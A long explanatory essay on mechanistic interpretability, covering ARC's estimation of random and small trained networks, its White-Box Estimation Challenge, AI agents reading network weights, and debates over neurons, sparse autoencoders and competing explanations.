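### Training on the estimates

A mechanistic estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it directly. The researchers tried this on distillation, in which a student network is trained to match a teacher network's outputs. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, the student had a width of 8, and both had four hidden layers. At each step, they adjusted the student to reduce the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs over all inputs, without running either network.

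The student learned well, but ordinary training on samples did slightly better with the same amount of computing. The researchers suggest this is because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The networks were also very narrow, and the method does poorly at small widths. The experiment shows that such training is possible, but it doesn't test whether a network trained this way would learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training samples, as ARC hopes.

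### Half-spaces and other random products

Before studying these networks, ARC worked on simpler problems. One was to find the probability that a random direction x lies on the positive side of each of k random vectors v₁, …, v_k. Each vector cuts space in half, so this probability is the fraction of space where k half-spaces overlap. It is also the probability that all k neurons in a single ReLU layer are active.

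The estimator has to account for the angles between the vectors. If the k conditions were independent, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ, but when two vectors are 60 degrees apart, a third of all directions lie on the positive side of both, not a quarter. ARC's estimator multiplies in one condition at a time. After each step, it replaces the exact function, which is too complicated to keep, with the closest polynomial of low degree. In 100 dimensions, the estimator needs polynomials of degree 2 to compete with 10,000 samples.

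The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) explains how to choose what to discard. The remaining conditions are random but have a known distribution, so the estimator can keep the parts of the function they are most likely to affect and drop the rest. The same approach can also estimate how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables. On both problems, the approach roughly matches or beats sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors.

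Permanents are harder. It is trivial to match sampling when every entry of the table is +1 or −1 at random, because the products being added are uncorrelated. But when the entries are 0 or 1, the products tend to be large or small together, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

All of these methods require the random parts to come from a known and fairly symmetrical distribution. In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had no general solution even for half-spaces whose vectors come from a lopsided bell curve. It also didn't know whether half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm would require an explanation π.

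### A contest against sampling

In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest for outsiders to improve on its method. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC admitted that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, but "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. Contestants could use any technique and as much help from language models as they liked. AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest with ARC, ranked entries by their squared error on random ReLU networks, with an adjustment in favor of entries that used less computation than the limit.

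The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget large enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

One successful idea was to choose the inputs more carefully. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs for every network. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than plain sampling's, and its score after the discount was 4.2 times better. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes a team that put most of its effort into analysing the weights and concluded that this was "the wrong branch". The team had misread a table in the contest's starter kit and believed for some time that its analytic method was winning.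 Its final entry, an improved form of sampling, beat plain sampling by a factor of 2.2 at equal compute.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account of the first phase. A contestant compiled it, with a language model's help, from other contestants' reports and the public leaderboard. The leaderboard rankings are provisional because AIcrowd awards the prizes on a separate set of networks that contestants haven't seen. After a rescore removed two anomalous entries, the leading entry had a squared error about one-eighteenth of plain sampling's, and its author had not published the method.

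Cumulant methods did badly at this depth. The first edition of the census lists a carefully checked version that tracked all the covariances and was 340 times worse than sampling on the same budget. One team found a way to represent the fourth cumulants that takes less compute, and cut the error of the K = 3 method by 77%. Its estimator was still about eight times worse than sampling with evenly spread inputs. Another contestant replaced the estimated means and covariances with the true ones at every layer, but the squared error was still about 8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling with the full budget. So at 32 layers, much of the error comes from assuming that the activations follow a bell curve, and better covariance estimates wouldn't remove it.

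The size of the budget also mattered. Extra computing time makes sampling more accurate but doesn't change the answer from a method with a fixed K. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling when both had a small budget, equal to 512 runs at width 256. At 32 layers they were about equally accurate. Going from 512 runs to 65,000 makes sampling's error about 127 times smaller, which accounts for much of the 340-fold gap. In the same comparison, the depth at which sampling became more accurate than the analytic method rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. That agrees with ARC's theory that its approach works better on wide networks.

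For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organizers therefore made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers. On 10 September, an estimator based on third cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, so the approach was at least competitive again.

The first phase's results count against ARC's current algorithms on deep networks. They can't refute ARC's claim about the best possible algorithm, because nobody knows what that is. With a few months, prize money and AI assistance, teams improved sampling much more easily than they found a replacement for it. The two approaches can also work together. One team analysed the first nine layers mathematically and used the result to correct its samples, which lowered the final error by about 18%.

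### Narrow and recurrent networks

Even with random weights, ARC doesn't know how to match sampling in some cases. One is when the network's width is fixed and the estimate has to become ever more accurate. Raising K isn't a reliable remedy, because at small widths it can make the estimate worse. The likely reason, given in a comment on *ARC progress update matching sampling* (2025), is that many of the series involved never converge. Adding terms to such a series improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it worse, and this is likely to happen sooner in narrower networks.

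Recurrent networks are probably harder. They apply the same weights at every step, so one step can strengthen a pattern that the previous step created. In an ordinary random MLP, each layer has its own random weights, so this would be unlikely to happen. Because a recurrent network can carry out any computation, the Alignment Research Center thinks an estimator for random ones might be major progress towards an estimator for everything.

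### The first trained layer

Cumulant propagation can ignore higher-order cumulants in a random network because the low-order ones matter most. Training breaks this assumption, because gradient descent can build a network in which a particular relation among, say, ten neurons matters a great deal. Hilton expects that π would have to identify such relations.

Researchers have had some success with simpler versions of this method on trained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* credits Fischer and colleagues with using means and covariances to train small networks in 2022, on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Their inputs were real images, which they summarized with separate cumulants for each digit. A bell-curve approximation can therefore be good enough to train a small classifier, but its estimates might still be inaccurate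 for rare failures or for inputs as varied as human text.

ARC's first attempt to explain a trained network uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights going into that layer stay random, and gradient descent trains only the weights coming out of it. The output before the last activation function is then close to a polynomial in the inputs. ARC would store the polynomial's coefficients in π, with one table for each degree. It believes an explaining algorithm could learn these tables alongside gradient descent. If the hidden layer is wide enough, π has room for all the tables the estimator needs.

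The estimator would then have to combine the tables into the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the output, each of which is a sum of infinitely many terms. When the hidden layer is extremely large compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. When the layer is large but not extremely so, ARC needs a way to recognize negligible terms without calculating them. In November 2025, it reported substantial progress on this but no complete solution.

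## A test on trained networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has also studied trained networks small enough to analyse by hand. Its AlgZoo collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on one of four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which is the third position for the list 3, 5, 4. Matolcsi was among those who worked on these networks.

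Each network reads the list one number at a time. It has d hidden neurons, which all start at zero, and when the number xₜ arrives it updates them by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ),

where h holds the neurons' values, A is a table of d × d weights and b is a list of d weights. A and b stay the same at every step. After the last number, another table C turns the neurons' values into one score per position, and the highest score gives the network's answer. For a list of n numbers there are d + d² + nd weights. Two neurons and two numbers make 10 weights, four neurons and three numbers make 32, and 16 neurons and ten numbers make 432.

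The numbers in the test lists are independent draws from a standard bell curve, so the input distribution is known exactly. ARC wants to derive each network's accuracy from its weights.

### Ten weights

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a version of the 10-weight network by hand that always finds the smaller number. Its weights are b = (1, −1), A with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and C with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the first number, x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The scores are then x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second. Given 3 and 5, the network gives the two positions scores of 2 and −2 and correctly picks the first.

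The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. Rescaling its neurons makes b exactly (1, −1) without changing any output. Because ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero, the network is linear wherever the same neurons stay on. The plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) divides into six such regions, all wedge-shaped. In four of them, only one neuron is on at the end. Both are on in the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes.

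In every slice, the second score minus the first has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with a₀ and a₁ both positive. A perfect network needs this to be positive exactly when x₀ is larger. In the four slices away from the line, a₀ and a₁ differ, but x₀ and x₁ are far enough apart for the sign to come out right anyway. In the two slices that contain the line, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network's dividing line therefore tilts slightly away from the true one, and the network is wrong only for pairs that fall between the two.

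A slope that is off by 1/2,048 tilts a diagonal line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Over both slices this adds up to 1/2,048. Pairs drawn from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate is

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations. Measuring the same rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

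ARC also counted the surprise in this explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each entry of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each slice away from the line
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains afterwards because the calculation is nearly exact. The count may be a little high. In the slices away from the line, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the entries of A, so the first group of checks already shows which is larger, and 36 bits would be enough.

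ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together in the two slices that matter. A match would make this a full understanding. But ARC has no independent measurement of that optimisation. If each weight takes 32 bits, the weights set only an upper limit of 320 bits on it.

### Too many regions to check

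With two neurons and two steps, each neuron is either on or off at each step, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which only six occur. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and ten steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these are impossible, but the number of regions that do occur can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Checking the regions one by one then fails on both of ARC's measures. At 32 bits per weight, training can't have used more than 13,824 bits of optimisation on the 432-weight network. If each region added one bit of surprise, the explanation would exceed that limit after 13,824 regions. Checking would also take far longer than sampling, which estimates the average well after a few thousand inputs, however many regions there are.

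ARC already considered this kind of check inadequate for the 32-weight network, which is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For example, if the two neurons of a 10-weight network were exact mirror images, changing the sign of both inputs would swap the neurons, so checking three slices would also cover the other three. Noticing a symmetry adds some surprise, but reduces the total if it makes enough other checks unnecessary. A trained network is only roughly symmetrical, so relying on its symmetries introduces some error.

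ARC produced two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. The method roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation, on average over noisy copies of the network. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the 10-weight network. The analysis also let ARC build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

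### Sixteen neurons

The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found two, numbered 2 and 4, that together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 4 records how much the newest number raises the maximum, and neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier. On the list 3, 5, 4 they go through these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
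|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from this maximum. Neuron 6 subtracts the newest number from a maximum that leaves out the second-newest, and neuron 1 subtracts it from one that leaves out the third-newest. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. In the list 3, 5, 4, removing the 3 or the 4 leaves a maximum of 5, but removing the 5 leaves a maximum of 4.

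ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. It needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16. Each maximum also includes zero among the values compared, so the network can't identify the second-largest number when fewer than two numbers on the list are positive. That happens about 1.1% of the time, which may explain most of the remaining errors.

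None of this gives a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Suppose someone used the handmade network's 99% as the estimate. It would be 3.7 percentage points too high, and sampling would typically do as well after about 33 runs. ARC lists three gaps:

- It has made use of only five neurons whose connections are mostly close to zero, and most of the other 11 have denser connections.
- It can't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.
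- Its descriptions are approximate, and it hasn't accounted for the errors, which grow as the neurons get more complicated.

ARC therefore set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error as low as sampling achieves with the same amount of computation. Again, the error should be averaged over noisy copies of the network or, better, over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC supplies five more networks of the same design. It expects a solution to combine the search for recognisable neurons with the symmetry method, and to automate most of this.

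### What readers found

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One found that a simple linear formula fitted the values of four neurons well, including 1, 6 and 7, using three quantities: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how many steps ago the largest appeared. The reader also said that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

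A second reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. With the list simplified, the neurons' combined values follow a spiral over time, and the position on the spiral shows which step a number came from. An adjustment about a quarter as large keeps the network from confusing the largest number with the second-largest. Someone then asked whether this analysis could be used to estimate the accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader worked out which neurons are on at each step, so that the whole sequence could be treated as a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. This clarified the mechanism but did not produce an estimate.

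The network's accuracy rises to 100% when the eight smaller numbers are zero, so its mistakes on ordinary lists depend on those numbers. An account that leaves them out can describe the mechanism well and explain why the network usually works, but it can't explain why the network fails 4.7% of the time. The fit to the neurons' values has a similar weakness, because a small error in a neuron hardly affects the fit but can change the answer when two scores are close. The fit also came from running the network, so relying on it elsewhere is the kind of extrapolation that ARC forbids.

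In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a participant in ARC's contest on random networks posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly calculates the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights. According to the summary, the tool and sampling both give 0.953019. This agreement is suspiciously close, because sampling would need about 180 billion runs to fix the sixth decimal place. The tool may well have sorted the errors in a sample by type and added them up, which would always reproduce the sample's total. The code is private, and ARC hasn't confirmed the result.

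### Attempts by AI agents

AI agents have become good at closely related work. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about creating, changing and analysing small networks. The agent could write and run its own analysis programs, but it could run a network at most 50 times and couldn't train anything. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer.

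In one of those problems, a recurrent network of about 20 neurons contains six counters, and the agent has to find how many steps each output takes to repeat, which can be more than 10¹³. The agent read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 versions without running any of the networks.

However, a program had written the weights of those counters, and 241 of the agent's 243 failures involved trained weights. Most of those 241 failures also depended on photographs or other real data that the agent couldn't see, which isn't a difficulty in AlgZoo. On trained networks that didn't depend on unseen data, the agent failed only 6% of the time. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 of 30 especially hard problems, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra.

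Network size doesn't seem to be prohibitive either. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights even without tools, though it did worse at 3,457.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani did not ask for an estimate that competes with sampling, so their results don't meet ARC's challenge. As of early December 2026, no published method is known to have met it, perhaps partly because few people have tried. Twenty participants in ARC's contest on random networks produced write-ups, and jamesrahenry reports in *Predicting a network without running* that AI agents ran most of the experiments in nearly all of the late write-ups. A similar effort on AlgZoo could quickly lead to a method that meets the challenge. An agent would still need a method that works on noisy copies and other seeds, since the accuracy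 of one network is easy to look up.

### One wide layer

ARC's theoretical work on trained networks uses a very different design, with one wide hidden layer. There, the explanation π stores the coefficients of a polynomial, and the estimator has to turn them into cumulants.

With a single input x and a polynomial of degree 2, the calculation is short. Write the output as

f(x) = a + bx + c(x² − 1).

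If x comes from a standard bell curve, the first three cumulants of f are

mean: a

variance: b² + 2c²

third cumulant: 6b²c + 8c³.

The estimator uses only the coefficients and needs no samples. With many inputs, b becomes a list, c becomes a table, and each product becomes a sum over entries that share an input. A network's polynomial also has terms of every higher degree, so each cumulant becomes an infinite sum.

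For 100 inputs, the table of coefficients for degree 3 has a million entries, about the number of trained weights in a layer with a million neurons. In return for requiring such wide layers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for a strong guarantee that the estimator will match sampling for every setting of the trained weights, on average over the random weights. ARC thought the finished algorithm might still be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

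Even a complete solution would not apply to the 432-weight network, which is narrow, uses the same weights at every step and has no random layer. ARC would first have to extend the method to networks that are deeper, narrower and trained in every layer. Hilton expects the step from random to trained networks to be much harder than the random case was.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Sampling is enough to measure the accuracy of a network this small. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second and estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The network's errors are also common, which makes their rate easy to estimate by sampling. ARC is interested in events too rare to sample, and a method could be useful for those even if it did worse than sampling here. A test closer to that purpose might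 measure how often the network picks the smallest number on the list.

Loosening the ban on observed correlations would be a mistake. A researcher who could measure how the neurons vary together might well turn the readers' findings into an accurate estimate, but measuring the accuracy directly would be easier. More importantly, a measured correlation gives no information about a mechanism that was inactive during the measurements. The standard is otherwise fairly lenient. It allows π to be as large as the network and requires only a good average over noisy copies or seeds. ARC generally considers it easier to meet than a full understanding by surprise accounting, but would still call success on the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough.

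The partial findings are useful for other purposes. ARC used them to build better networks by hand, and someone who wanted to repair the trained network would know where to start. But a developer who wants to know how often a model will do something disastrous can't use a description that leaves out the cases in which the model fails.

### From 432 weights to a trillion

A model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times the size of the largest network ARC has analysed closely. Language models can also find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC regards fully understanding AlgZoo as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doubts that any other approach to interpretability can explain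 them either.

This is strong evidence that people can't fully explain a large model by hand. It is weaker evidence against ARC's plan, because the researchers and readers started from finished weights, while ARC wants an algorithm to build the explanation during training. Recording every training step takes little compute for networks this small, so researchers can't blame a lack of access to the training run for long. If ARC had an algorithm that could follow training and record the structure as it formed, AlgZoo would be an easy place to test it.

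Small networks may also be harder to explain, for their size, than large ones. ARC's best methods rely on many small contributions adding up to something close to a bell curve, and 16 neurons are too few for that. A layer of 12,000 neurons could be easier to describe statistically, even though it has far more weights. But a large network can also contain narrow mechanisms, in which a few neurons matter a great deal and interact in ways as hard to describe as those of the 16 in AlgZoo. These mechanisms would still need to be explained, even if greater width makes the rest of the network easier.

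## How much of a language model current methods explain

The largest network that ARC has analysed closely has 432 parameters, but other interpretability researchers study language models with billions or sometimes trillions of parameters. They look for explanations that people can read, and they accept partial ones. Their results show how much of a large model anyone can explain today and what those explanations leave out.

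### Features and attribution graphs

Most of this work describes a model in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of coding error. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons aren't a natural unit for people to understand, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons.

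To separate the concepts again, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f

Here E and D are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. Training lowers the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is largest.

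A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that much behaviour comes from interactions between components in different layers, and researchers model these interactions as circuits. An attribution graph is a circuit for one prompt. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the model with features, run the prompt, and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, part of the graph might lead from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The usual method takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

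### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

The simplest measure is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Even a small gap matters if the model depends on what is missing, so researchers also put the rebuilt activations into the model and check how much worse it predicts text.

They often report the result as a percentage of loss recovered. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 10.0 when researchers set one layer's output to zero, and to 2.2 when they use the rebuilt activations instead. The autoencoder has then recovered

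(10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 97.5%.

A loss of 2.2 may be typical of a much weaker model, so the explanation may be less complete than it sounds. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Google DeepMind's team used measures like these to track its progress for much of 2024. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a perfect score would have been fantastic but unrealistic, and that it didn't know what anyone could conclude from a smaller, non-zero error. It also found that the error "shows no signs of going away".

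In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They added that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves, so the share could be quite different for prompts from ordinary use.

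Part of what remains unexplained is what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and part is attention. DeepMind's team also names superposition across layers and self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has switched off, so that the component looks less important than it is. Long tasks add another gap because each graph covers the choice of a single word. Explaining how a model wrote 10,000 words while using tools would take 10,000 graphs and some account of how they fit together.

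### Single neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The best-known case is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

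Cammarata thinks that neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things mostly started with one thing and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that it detected a V shape common to both.

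The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it. It depends on what the auditor counts as one job and how many weak activations they include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages, which an auditor could count as a second job or as part of the first.

Other groups reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires on seemingly unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts still depend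 on many neurons, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

Describing a model in terms of its own neurons, rather than learned features, avoids the error that comes from replacing the model's activations with a second network's approximation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these descriptions can be as sparse as those from autoencoders, and traced circuits directly from neuron to neuron. Ignoring neurons that fire weakly still introduces some error.

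### What the neuron results measure

The most detailed tests, by Cammarata's colleagues, are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%.

A scaling law that OpenAI fitted in 2020 gives a rough idea of how large a 2.9% rise in loss is. Under this law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so training with about 44% less compute would produce the same rise. The law is old and this model may not follow it closely, but the weak activations together seem to contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

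An average can also hide rare mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism matters on one word in a million, and removing it adds 10 to the loss on that word. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001. If the normal loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which could include the effect of removing several thousand such mechanisms.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. If the judge is wrong equally often on both kinds of passage, it wrongly predicts firing on 5% of random passages. For a neuron that fires on one passage in a thousand, that would mean about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

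A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with simulated ones, predicted from a description of one or two English sentences. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. But the test covers one neuron at a time, and if every neuron were simulated at once, the errors would build up from layer to layer.

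Larger models also use more neurons for each word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That many neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but a complete explanation has to show that too.

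*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Hilton thought researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because naming most neurons is very different from deriving the model's behaviour. In ARC's work on AlgZoo, for example, researchers know what several of a network's 16 neurons do but still can't calculate how often the network makes a mistake.

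The descriptions also come from text that someone has already run through the model. Tigges and colleagues searched a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or word fragments, for each neuron's strongest activations. A cue that appears once in a trillion tokens has about a 1% chance of being in such a corpus. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally studied mechanisms to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen. The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus, so they can look beyond the data to some extent, but they would still have to guess any cue they didn't know about.

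The findings could nevertheless help ARC. If a few strong activations account for most of a computation, an explanation π might need to record fewer relations between neurons than in the worst case. ARC would still need an estimator that can use those relations, and would have to keep the weak activations wherever they affect a rare outcome.

### Many explanations for one network

A readable explanation can pass every standard test and still have thousands of rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the exclusive or of two inputs, a and b. There are several ways to build this from simpler operations, including

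(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The two formulas always give the same final answer, but their intermediate steps can differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets in the first formula are true and both brackets in the second are false. So it should be possible to find out which formula the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits that give the right answers and found 85. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations that fitted the activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

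They then started from the formulas, testing only two, with interchange interventions. These involve running the network on one input, swapping in some activations from another input, and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Across the two formulas, 159 different placements within the network passed perfectly, including at least one for each formula.

The problem got worse with size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, though the effect faded after four operations. Language models do many tasks, which is some reason to expect fewer competing readings in them. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

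Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also suggest testing it by several independent criteria. They don't prove that either remedy works, and they think a unique explanation may not be achievable.

ARC could still estimate probabilities if a network had several competing explanations, since a developer can use any explanation that gives accurate estimates for the whole network. Many of the competing explanations in the experiment exist only because each circuit ignores part of the network and has to be right on just four combinations of inputs, a much weaker requirement than ARC's. Competing explanations are a bigger problem for anomaly detection, which depends on which mechanism produced an output.

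### Explanations that fit any network

The interchange test becomes meaningless if researchers can use any translation between the network and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation matches the two. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A powerful enough translation can then recover the whole input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself, so its success gives no information about the network.

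They confirmed this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "Anna and Tom were at the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". These models can't do the task, but with a flexible enough translation they scored 100% on the interchange test for an algorithm that can.

Restricting the translation to linear maps, which only add up activations with fixed weights, removes the problem. This assumes that networks store information linearly, which has held up fairly well for large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information non-linearly, so the assumption may not hold for future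 designs.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a translation's complexity against its accuracy. ARC's surprise accounting is an attempt to provide one. A translation that carries out the algorithm itself would need many carefully chosen settings, and each would add to the explanation's total surprise. The experiments also suggest that complexity is the right thing to count, because the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as the models trained. But ARC can't yet count surprise reliably for a network of that size.

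### Success as evidence of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data is evidence that it contains an explanation. A network that does well on examples it has never seen must have learned some regularity, whereas one trained on random labels can only memorise them. This regularity means the network can be described more briefly than by listing everything it does. They call the ideal description of this kind, written in terms of the structures the network has learned, its ur-explanation, and they argue that each network has only one.

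On this view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. This standard would probably rule out many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues found, since those only had to predict which side of a threshold an activation fell on. In practice, researchers still disagree about what a given network does. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two published explanations that contradict each other about the same model on the same task.

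The argument from success supports ARC's belief that trained networks have structure. It is weaker evidence that the structure can be explained in terms people understand, because a short description that a computer can use may mean nothing to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat human understanding as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it's true. Success on new data also provides no evidence about mechanisms that stayed inactive during the tests.

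### The dispute over ambition

By late 2025 the field disagreed about whether to keep aiming for full understanding. DeepMind's team had dropped this as a main goal because it was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and wanted to work on tasks with a measurable link to safety. Sparse autoencoders often did worse on such tasks than hoped. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong.

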